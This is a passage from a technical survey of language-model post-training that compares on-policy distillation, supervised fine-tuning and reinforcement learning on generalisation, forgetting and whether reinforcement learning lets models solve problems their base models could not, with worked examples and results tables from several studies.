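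Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The reverse KL is 0.31. An estimate based only on the token the student wrote is −0.41 in 60% of cases and 1.39 in the rest. The average is correct, but single estimates vary widely. DeepSeek found that this variance often made training unstable, so it compared the full distributions over the vocabulary. Motif 3's developers used only the written token's probability, although their software could handle the full distributions.

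KAT-Coder's developers chose on-policy distillation because averaging the specialists' weights, or doing SFT on one domain after another, often improves one skill but weakens another. SFT on fixed text also brings back the mismatch between training and use. However, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation from several teachers, and merging the weights recovered most of the gains.

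*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and dispenses with training for specialists that share a base model. For a single linear layer, matching all the teachers is a least-squares problem. If teacher $k$ has the weight matrix $W_k$, and $C_k$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$ that reach the layer, the solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_k W_kC_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k C_k\Big)^{-1}.$$

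Each teacher's weights count most for the kinds of input that teacher receives most often. The inputs come from a few hundred answers that the teachers generated, so the student doesn't need to generate any text, despite the method's name. The merged model was more accurate on average than either of its two teachers. The method requires teacher and student to have the same size and architecture, so it can't be used to distill a large model into a small one.

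*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) finds that even on-policy distillation can fail to transfer some of the specialist teachers' abilities, depending on the student's starting weights. The teachers can only score what the student writes, so they can do little to teach a skill the student never begins to use. The paper proposes starting the student from an average of the teachers' weights, then adding more of a teacher's weights during training when the student lags behind in that teacher's skill. Training can also erode abilities that no teacher covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra countered this by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher.

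These results weaken the case that a student must write its own training text when it already resembles its teachers. The specialist teachers share a base model, and the student starts from the average of their weights, so it begins close to all of them. Agarwal and colleagues' students were much smaller than their teacher, so they could make more errors that the teacher's text would never contain.

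### What a teacher cannot supply

On-policy distillation needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, and Lambert notes that student and teacher must normally share a tokenizer, the scheme that divides text into tokens. A developer can do SFT on answers from a competitor's model, but can't use that model for on-policy distillation if it returns only text. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger teacher, although some use a copy of the same model as the teacher and give it extra information in its prompt.

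The objective also sets a ceiling, because the divergence reaches zero when the student's distributions match the teacher's. Perfect distillation therefore produces a copy of the teacher. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B into the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Other researchers had made the teacher from that same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. Distillation on 17,000 problems raised the student's score over six mathematics benchmarks from 42.4% to 53.7%, closing 84% of the gap to the teacher's 55.9%.

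Distillation needed very few problems. The student reached between 48.0% and 51.7% after training on a single problem, depending on the problem, and 53.6% after training on eight selected hard ones. Hard problems worked best, including some that neither model could solve. Distillation on those unsolved problems improved accuracy on other problems, even though GRPO would have provided no training signal on them.

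The benefit seems to have come from the length of the answers. With the usual limit of 7,168 tokens, training on one hard problem raised accuracy by 3.9 points more than training on one easy problem. When Hou and colleagues cut off all answers at 1,024 tokens, the difference shrank to 0.5 points. The student also moved closest to the teacher on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It apparently learned when to reconsider a step or try another approach, and it could learn this from a problem for which the teacher did not have the solution. A single problem can hardly have taught it much new mathematics, so most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the student.

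### Adding a verifier

A reward can give the student a target beyond the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues had already tried this in 2023 with the objective

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[D(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)],$$

where $D$ is the chosen divergence and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether an article supported its summary. With enough weight on the reward, a student with 250 million parameters wrote more factually consistent summaries than its 3-billion-parameter teacher. More weight on distillation made the summaries more like the human-written ones but reduced the gain in consistency.

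In 2026 some developers still kept rewards separate from distillation. Motif 3's developers switched off the verifier during distillation, and Solar Open 2's used the KL divergence as the whole objective. In both cases, any rewards were applied earlier, when the specialists were trained.

Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, found that simply adding GRPO's loss to the distillation loss had almost no effect. They propose a method called VOPD that uses the verifier to adjust the teacher's target. For each prompt, the student writes four answers. VOPD computes the correlation $c$ between the verifier's scores and how much more likely the teacher makes each answer than a reference model does, in this case the student before training. The student then learns from the target

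$$q(a\mid s)\propto \pi_T(a\mid s)^{1+\lambda c}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{-\lambda c},$$

where $a$ is a possible next token, $s$ is the text so far and $\lambda=0.25$.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the teacher gives the first one 60% while the reference gives it 30%. The target for that token rises to 67% if the teacher's preferences agree perfectly with the verifier ($c=1$) and falls to 52% if they are exactly opposed ($c=-1$). A related method, ExOPD, uses no verifier and always goes beyond the teacher by the same amount.

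The teacher was a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning. One student was Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and the other was Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen3-1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.97 | 31.01 |
| On-policy distillation | 64.71 | 50.88 |
| Distillation plus GRPO | 64.75 | 50.97 |
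| ExOPD | 65.25 | 52.34 |
| VOPD | 66.38 | 53.32 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 64.16 | 64.16 |

The student the same size as the teacher scored 2.2 points above it, and the smaller student scored almost 11 points below it. The verifier accounts for only part of the larger student's lead. Plain distillation put that student half a point above the teacher, which may be chance, and ExOPD added another half point. The best measure of the verifier's contribution is VOPD's advantage over ExOPD, which was about one point for either student.

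With the smaller student, the verifier could also add little in about 65% of the groups of four, because their answers were all correct or all wrong. The correlation is undefined for such a group, so VOPD treats it much as ExOPD would. Using groups of eight reduced that share slightly but made little difference to accuracy. Shi and colleagues also compared values of $\lambda$ on two of the benchmarks included in the average, and 0.25 scored best on both, so the result may be slightly inflated.

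Reinforcement learning can also follow distillation. JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B was trained with SFT on R1's answers and then with reinforcement learning, which added 13.5 points in Hou and colleagues' tests. It still scored below its teacher. On AIME 2024 it reached 55.8%, 24 points below DeepSeek's figure for R1, a model more than 400 times its size.

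## Generalisation and forgetting

Most of the experiments so far tested models on problems similar to the training problems. Bansal and colleagues also tested other subjects and found that, in their small model, SFT on mathematics lowered scores on those subjects, while GRPO barely changed them. During 2025 several groups made the more general claim that a model that trains on its own samples does better on altered versions of the new task and forgets less of what it could do before.

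### Altered versions of the training task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model must make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the rule. An ace, a 2, a 3 and a jack can make 24 as 10 × 2 + 3 + 1 under the training rule and as 11 × 2 + 3 − 1 under the test rule. In navigation, the model gives compass directions during training and relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. Two other tests change only the images, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

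Every run started from a model already trained with some SFT. One copy continued with SFT and another with PPO, using the same amount of compute.

| Change from training | Starting model | After PPO | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New kind of directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New kind of directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
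| Red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The card scores are percentages of games solved, and the scores for new directions are percentages of single steps that were correct. PPO improved every score and SFT lowered every one. SFT's near-zero navigation scores may not mean that the model lost the ability to navigate, because a model that keeps answering "northeast" when only "left" and "right" count will get almost every step wrong. PPO gained only 3 to 3.5 points on the new card values, so "generalizes" somewhat overstates the result on that task. The percentages for other cities match 3, 14 and 2 routes out of 18, so that test appears to be very small.

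During PPO training, the model could also revise its answers after feedback from the verifier. On the text version of the card game, PPO's gain under the new rule was about 6 points with ten verification steps and 0.5 points with one. Practice with feedback therefore seems to matter a good deal here, apart from any benefit of on-policy sampling. PPO's results depended on its starting point. Without any SFT, the base model's output was so rambling that the verifier could not extract an answer to reward. After too much SFT, PPO could not restore performance under the new rule.

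Robot control shows a similar gap. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which robots succeeded in about 75% of attempts in unfamiliar settings after reinforcement learning and 55% after SFT. A rerun of the reinforcement learning came close to the original result.

### Hard examples in the fine-tuning data

GRPO skips problems on which all the sampled answers are wrong, while SFT trains on every example in its dataset. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this difference explains much of the generalisation gap in models that process images.

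They had Qwen2.5-VL models answer each training example eight times. An example was easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each kind. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy (%) at classifying ordinary photos like those in training, artistic renditions, and photos chosen because they mislead classifiers.

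| Training examples | Ordinary photos | Artistic renditions | Misleading photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary photos as much as medium ones did, but seriously reduced it on the other two tests. They also produced larger gradients, so a few of them could dominate training. Only 13.5% of the full training set was hard, and even a 5% share of hard examples lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 3.7 points.

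With the hard examples removed, SFT generalised better on average than GRPO. On four unfamiliar tests of classification and of locating described objects, the 7B model averaged 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO, 60.4% after SFT on medium examples and 61.1% after SFT on easy and medium examples. (The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1%.) GRPO still did best on some individual tests, including both object-location tests with the 3B model. Filtering and SFT together took between a fifth and a third of GRPO's training time.

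Chaudhry tested the same idea on integer problems and found that choosing the problems in advance did not improve RFT. The two results are compatible because RFT already has such a filter, as problems the model never solves give it nothing to train on. Lu and colleagues' SFT used answers from outside, and its hard examples were those whose correct answers the model almost never gave. Removing them therefore kept the training data close to what the model would already produce, even though people had written the labels. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. On ordinary photos, the 7B model scored 93.7% with the hard examples and 91.4% without them.

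### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provided evidence on unrelated abilities in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no KL penalty. SFT in mathematics and chemistry used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

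A method can look good at retaining old abilities because it has learned little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task scores each method reached at a given accuracy on the new task. As new-task accuracy rose, old-task scores stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. For SFT on chemistry, the trade-off was much the same in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

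Some of the loss could have been superficial, such as answers in the wrong format. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a network small enough to train about 500 times per method. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training covered only the digits, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "0" was a correct answer for a 4. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how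 far the weights or activations had moved explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Suppose any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and the starting network, shown a 4, gives 40% to the label 4, 10% to the label 0 and 50% to odd labels. Removing the odd labels and rescaling produces a network that gives 80% to 4 and 20% to 0, so its answer is always correct. Training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 produces a network that gives 100% to 0, which is also always correct. The KL divergence from the starting network, weighted by the new network's probabilities, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the first new network and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for the second.

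Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always earn the reward, the rescaled one is closest to the original model's. Under idealised conditions, which real networks don't meet exactly, policy gradients with 0-or-1 rewards also converge to the closest such policy that the model can represent. SFT instead moves the model toward the distribution of its labels, however far that is from the original. When they gave SFT labels from the closest correct distribution, it forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning also retained as much as reinforcement learning itself. These results suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

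Learning from wrong answers does not seem to be why GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT. On the chemistry task, training only on correct answers from the current model preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. An offline method that also penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

By the same proof, the starting model's correct answers are samples from the closest correct distribution, so the theory makes the awkward prediction that RFT causes very little forgetting.

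### Why one draw of the model's own answers is not enough

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that RFT causes a lot of forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and tested each on the other tasks plus mathematics and safety. After training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B's average score on the other tests fell by 34.6 points with RFT, 28.9 with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.3 with GRPO.

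The closest correct distribution seems to be a good target only if the model ends up near it. RFT made two passes over at most five answers per prompt, so the model could learn the peculiarities of those answers. The KL divergences from the starting model fit this explanation. On instruction following, they were 52.4 for Llama trained with RFT and 2.6 for the same model trained with GRPO.

The next table covers the larger models. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

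| Model and method | Instruction following | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
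| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

After SFT on Countdown using the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, the 8B Llama model's win rate in general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little in most cases, so GRPO's group comparison can't be what protects old abilities. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

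Chen and colleagues got a different result when they again trained two Qwen models on their own correct answers but had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. With this version of iterated RFT, the models matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT and forgot little or nothing.

Chen and colleagues explain the results with the two directions of the KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the penalised reward, SFT on its answers minimises the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the model, while reinforcement learning maximises

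$$J=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,$$

which amounts to minimising the reverse KL. One might expect the reverse KL to forget more, because it lets a model concentrate on one kind of answer and drop the rest. In a simulation with bell curves, this happened when the model was a single curve that had to move from old knowledge towards a new task. When the model had one curve for each, the reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and largely left the first alone, while the forward KL reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 12 percentage points.

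This picture is helpful but not quite an explanation. In the two-curve simulation, training with the forward KL used a learning rate 15 times as high as training with the reverse KL, because at the lower rate it did not learn the new task in the allotted 1,000 steps. Training with the reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task lay far from the second curve. The formula requires a KL penalty, yet models trained with GRPO usually retained old abilities without one.

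In Chen and colleagues' runs, distance from the starting model also predicted forgetting less well than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO always stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than SFT, but between the two kinds of SFT, the one that moved further sometimes forgot less.

### Separating the writer from the learning rate

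In these comparisons, switching from SFT to reinforcement learning changed the loss and the feedback as well as the source of the text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, used distillation to vary the source separately. A teacher can score every token in text generated by either model, so they tested student-generated and teacher-generated text with both directions of the KL divergence and two learning rates, 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵.

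Their main experiments distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B on medical reasoning, science questions and a three-number version of Countdown. They first trained a separate teacher for each task. Each student then trained for 150 steps, with three seeds per combination.

The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. The direction of the KL divergence mattered much more. With the forward KL, every combination of writer and learning rate averaged 71% to 73%, compared with 35% to 72% for the reverse KL.

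Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the higher rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whoever wrote the training text. With the forward KL, the higher rate gave about the same accuracy on the new task as the lower rate, despite the extra forgetting. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

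The result for forgetting held when Piskorz and colleagues estimated the divergence from single sampled tokens. It also broadly held when they stopped limiting the size of the gradients, although training on student-written text with the forward KL then gave particularly poor results on the unrelated benchmarks.

### Why the reverse KL depends on who writes

The gradients of the two divergences explain the difference in accuracy. Let $\pi_S(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ be the student's and the teacher's probability for a token $v$ at some position. The derivatives with respect to the student's logit for that token are

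$$\text{forward: }\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v),\qquad\text{reverse: }\pi_S(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)\Big].$$

A negative derivative means that training raises the token's probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. For the first, the derivatives come out as follows:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
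| 0.001 | 0.5 | −0.499 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | +0.50 | +3.45 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | +0.50 | +6.91 |

In the top row, the student assigns low probability to a token that the teacher often uses. The forward KL gradient pushes that probability up about 70 times as strongly as the reverse KL gradient, which almost vanishes because it carries the factor $\pi_S(v)$. In the other rows, the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher assigns low probability. The reverse KL gradient pushes the student's probability down strongly, and it grows without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero.

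The reverse KL is thus good at removing the student's bad habits but poor at teaching it tokens it never uses. These habits lead to positions that appear in the student's own text but may never appear in the teacher's. The forward KL gives a useful signal wherever the two distributions differ, and each of its derivatives with respect to the logits stays between −1 and 1. Piskorz and colleagues prove that, as a result, a small change in which texts the student sees changes the forward-KL update only slightly, provided that the logits don't respond too sharply to changes in the weights. No comparable general bound exists for the reverse KL.

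To test this, they mixed the two models' probabilities to generate text ranging from somewhat beyond the student's style to somewhat beyond the teacher's. On Countdown at the lower learning rate, accuracy with the forward KL varied by only 5.2 points across this range, while accuracy with the reverse KL improved markedly as the text became more like the student's.

In another experiment, the teacher was told to reason in Spanish. The students switched almost completely to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with the reverse KL, which mostly kept writing in English. Presumably, Spanish words were so unlikely after an English beginning that the reverse KL did little to raise their probability.

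### When the student's own text still helped

Piskorz and colleagues also tested the Countdown students on harder puzzles with four numbers, without further training. Students trained on more student-like text scored 10 to 15% higher, with either direction of the KL divergence. This supports Chu and colleagues' claim about altered tasks better than their own experiment does, because the feedback and the loss stayed the same.

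The advantage did not reliably last, and a high score after distillation was a poor guide to which student would be best after further reinforcement learning. After 300 more steps on four-number puzzles, the best students included some that had trained on the teacher's text with the forward KL and started near 0%. Students trained with the reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly at first, but their rewards later collapsed.

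Training on the student's own text may also help more when answers are longer, since more mistakes can accumulate in them. The teacher's answers in the main experiments averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, student-written text with the reverse KL at the lower learning rate gave the highest accuracy. This is only weak evidence, because Piskorz and colleagues ran each combination once and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. The learning rate still determined most of the forgetting, even over 1,000 steps.

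### Where the reward leaves a choice

Piskorz and colleagues' results rule out the broad claim that a model's own text protects its old abilities under any objective, but they do little to weaken the narrower claim in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues argue there that when a checker returns only right or wrong, many different behaviours are accepted, and on-policy sampling favours one close to the starting model. In distillation, the teacher sets a target probability for every token, which pulls the student towards the same behaviour whether it trains on its own text or on other text. Their theory therefore gives little reason to expect the source of the text to matter in distillation.

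The learning rate probably doesn't explain all the forgetting in the earlier studies either. Shenfeld and colleagues' sweep for SFT included 10⁻⁵, the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues saw almost no loss, and reinforcement learning still offered a better trade-off. Chen and colleagues used half that rate for their 7B and 8B models, and SFT still lost up to 38.5 points on other tasks. With their small models, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but RFT then fell short of the accuracy it had reached at the higher rate, even after ten passes. A teacher's full distributions may allow fast learning at a low rate, whereas SFT uses only one chosen token at each position.

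The best evidence for sparse rewards is Chen and colleagues' comparison of RFT with its iterated version. Both used the same checker and loss and trained on the model's own correct answers, but only the iterated version, which refreshed those answers, kept the old abilities. The comparison covers two Qwen models and two tasks. Refreshing the answers also gave the model more distinct text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model needed answers from its current state or just more variety than five answers per prompt could provide.

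## Does reinforcement learning find solutions the base model lacks?

Training a model on its own fresh samples tends to keep it close to the starting model. This helps it retain old abilities, but it also makes sampling from the current policy a weak form of exploration, because the model mostly produces answers that were already likely. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, and such groups are rare on problems the model seldom solves.

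| Success probability | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 64 | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts will usually count as solved at pass@256, yet about 12 out of 13 groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so give GRPO nothing to learn from. Larger groups help, but a solution that is half as likely needs about twice as many samples. Larger groups also don't reliably produce a better model. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. It was 45.4% with groups of 8, 48.7% with groups of 32 and only 45.1% with groups of 64.

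Reinforcement learning could still overcome this limit if training on easier problems makes solutions to hard ones more likely, but we can't tell from the arithmetic how often that happens.

### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models at values of $k$ up to 1,024. For mathematics, they used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The base and trained models got the same prompts, which contained no worked examples.

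With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat their base models on all six mathematics benchmarks. The base models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at $k=128$. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but also lost the lead as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning, where training had started from instruction-tuned models. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

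Yue et al. (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes the base model's correct answers more frequent but adds no new reasoning. Part of their evidence was that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' answers. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, left similarly large gaps between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, extended the range of problems that a model could solve.

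The curves are good evidence that coverage shrank, but they don't show that the trained models gained nothing. Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves, not which ones, so a model that gains five problems and loses ten gets the same score as one that gains none and loses five.

### Lucky guesses, longer training and newly solved problems

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that base models owe much of their success at large $K$ to flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt reaches the right answer through correct, complete reasoning.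 The language model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this measure, DAPO's 32B model stayed ahead of its base model at every $K$ up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO can favour sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the result. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p_c$ of the answers is sound, the average advantages in a very large group are

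$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound answers},\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for unsound ones},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. The proof assumes groups large enough to give stable averages and to contain both right and wrong answers. It therefore says little about the disputed problems, where nearly every group of eight fails completely.

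Guessing probably explains only part of the result. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model could solve, with success rates below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the crossover also appeared in programming, where a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. CoT-Pass@K may also reward neat presentation, since it rejects incomplete reasoning and base models often write untidily.

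Another reply was that the earlier training runs had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues summarise their view as being that previous experiments may have stuck to one domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. They also report that Liu and colleagues saw new reasoning patterns emerge but acknowledged some loss at pass@k. This result weakens the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing, but it doesn't overturn the finding that coverage shrinks.

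In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Models of all sizes learned to solve some problems they had previously failed even at high $k$. But the researchers attribute most of the learning to self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own correct answers and so turns pass@k into pass@1. They then gave hints on problems where every attempt had failed, which suggests that they didn't expect ordinary sampling to solve many of those.

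### What a run of failures can establish

To show that a solution is new, one must show that the base model lacked it, and a finite number of samples can't do that. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate from $1-0.05^{1/256}$ that if 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success probability could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is still 0.3%. It would take about three million failures to show that a model solves a problem less than once in a million attempts.

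A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so strictly speaking it lacks no solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. The practical question is whether a feasible number of samples would include the solution.

Sampling settings can also make a solution look absent. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 5%, and the only alternative has 95%. The temperature lowers the 5% to about 0.7%, and the cutoff then removes the token. The solution can't appear under these settings however large $k$ is, although without them the model would choose that token about once in 20 attempts. Yue and colleagues did try other temperatures, but a pass@256 of zero always depends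 on both the model and the sampling settings.

### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems rather than averages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes with eight answers per problem, then tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 of these at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265.

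| Change from the base model | Problems | With 2 or more correct answers | With 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained after 2 passes | 70 of 265 | 27 | 3 |
| Gained after 20 passes | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost after 20 passes | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

The last two columns count correct answers among the 256 from the evaluation in which the model solved the problem. A single correct answer is weak evidence of change. If training did not change the success probability, it would be equally likely to fall in either batch of 256, so it would look like a gain half the time. Five correct answers would all fall in the later batch only about 3% of the time. By that test, only 3 of the 70 early gains are individually unlikely to be due to chance, and a few of the 265 problems could pass it by luck.

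Comparing gains with losses gives much stronger evidence that training changed the model. If it had changed nothing, a second round of sampling would have produced about as many gains as losses, not 152 gains and 38 losses. Yuan and colleagues also point out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints. That is too consistent to be explained by a single lucky answer, but it could still result from one unlucky evaluation of the base model. If the base model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it will fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, and the problem would then look newly solved at most of the later checkpoints. Sampling the base model another 256 times on each of the 265 problems would show how many gains to expect without any training.

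Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already nearly 1, so further updates on that problem can't raise it, but they can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most often. By the end of the run, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

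They then trained a version that updated only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. These updates could only penalise wrong answers, yet they raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training on wrong answers preserves variety. It is harder to reconcile with Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts with only wrong answers held back training, but that study measured reward and accuracy, which depend more on a model's usual answer than on its rare ones.

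A gentler version, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model, a difference of three problems out of 30. The method still raised pass@1 by 8.6 points on OlympiadBench, compared with 11.1 for GRPO. So it mostly preserved the base model's coverage, and the evidence that it added any comes from one small test and one training run.

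### Why rare solutions disappear

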